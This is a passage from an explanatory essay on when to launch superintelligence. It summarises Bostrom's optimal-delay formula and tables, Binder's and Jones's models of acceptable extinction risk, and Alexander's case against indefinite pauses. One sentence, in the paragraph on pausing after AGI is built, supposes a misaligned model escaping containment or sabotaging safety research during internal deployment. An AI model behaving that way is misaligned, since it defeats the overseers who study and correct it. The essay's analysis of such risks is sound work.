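This is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%. Both figures are risks of extinction, and Bostrom notes that the acceptable risk of misalignment could be higher, because a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone.

The 97% figure sounds like an argument for rushing, but it compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom's next model lets people wait while safety research reduces the danger. Its formula for the best delay is:

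t = (1/r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the risk of launching today and r is the rate at which research reduces it. The yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are m₀ and m₁, which Bostrom sets at 1/40 and 1/1,400. If the formula gives zero or a negative number, people should launch immediately. It gives the following delays for different speeds of research:

| Risk today | Risk halves every 6 months | Every 2 years | Every 10 years | Every 50 years | Every 200 years |
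|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 years | 1.2 years | None | None | None |
| 50% | 2.4 years | 5.9 years | 9.6 years | None | None |
| 80% | 2.8 years | 7.2 years | 16.4 years | 17.8 years | None |

The longest delays are best when the danger is high and research is fairly slow but still effective. A long delay is unnecessary if research is fast, and if research is very slow, the delay doesn't help people who will die before the risk falls much.

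The model probably overstates the harm of delay, at least at first, because it assumes a death rate of 1/40, or 2.5% a year. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.75% of the world's population a year, since most people alive today are far from old age. If the death rate m₀ is 0.7% instead, the best delay for a 50% risk that halves every two years rises from 5.9 to 9.6 years. The best delay is probably somewhat shorter than 9.6 years, because the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age.

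Bostrom also argues that the timing of a pause matters more than its length, because researchers can learn much more once they have the actual system to study. He expects very rapid safety progress for the first weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then diminishing returns. He therefore advises moving quickly towards AGI and pausing briefly before deploying it fully, often for months or a few years. This resembles Kokotajlo's 2024 guess that one well-timed year would bring half the benefit of ten. But Bostrom's strategy depends on developers being able to contain and study the system safely. If a misaligned model could escape or sabotage research during internal deployment, a pause that began after its creation might start too late.

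Bostrom thinks a relatively attractive way to pause is for the leading company to use its lead to work on safety, because the pause ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he says it is unclear which company is ahead now, and that any lead is only a few months. A government moratorium could last longer, though it might also become permanent or push AI work into the military, especially if it exempted national security.

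People alive today would choose different launch dates. A healthy 20-year-old can wait a decade at little personal risk, while someone with a terminal illness may have nothing to lose from an early launch. Bostrom thinks extra concern for the worst-off would generally favour launching sooner. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58 and fears that AI could kill him before he is 65, calls this kind of accelerationism "abhorrent" under present circumstances.

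### Future generations

Bostrom deliberately leaves out people who have not been born. Including them usually strengthens the case for waiting, because extinction would prevent later generations from existing, while ordinary deaths during a delay would not. The main risk of waiting is then that something else destroys humanity first. In Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), the best time to launch is when another year of safety work would reduce the danger from AGI by no more than the danger other threats pose during that year.

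Suppose that launching today carries a 50% risk of extinction, that this risk halves every ten years, and that all other threats combined have a 0.1% chance of destroying humanity each year.

| What people want to protect | Acceptable risk at launch | Best delay |
|---|---|---|
| The lives of people alive today, using Bostrom's death rates | 26% | 9.6 years |
| Humanity's long-term survival | 1.4% | 51 years |

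This is a much larger change than most disagreements about the size of the danger would produce. Binder was still surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a reasonable gamble for humanity, and warned that selfish decision-makers should be willing to accept a higher risk. An ageing leader who hoped superintelligence would extend his life would have a reason to launch it decades earlier than would be best for later generations.

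Jones finds that giving the future more weight can lower or raise the acceptable risk of extinction, depending on whether AI extends life. When γ is 2 and AI brings infinite consumption without extending life, giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too. This result assumes that people must choose between using AI now and never using it. If they could wait 50 years and then get the same medical advances with a much lower risk of extinction, nearly all future generations would still benefit.

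Even someone who cares mainly about the distant future has reasons not to delay advanced AI forever. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the AI Futures Project's AI 2027 scenario, gives several in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). International agreements can fail quickly, as the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran did. The project estimates that a country could hide about 1.5% of its AI chips from inspectors, and that a secret programme using them might achieve an intelligence explosion after a little over a decade. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics would also remain possible throughout the delay. Alexander concludes that these other dangers would eventually outweigh the remaining risk from AI, probably after decades rather than centuries.
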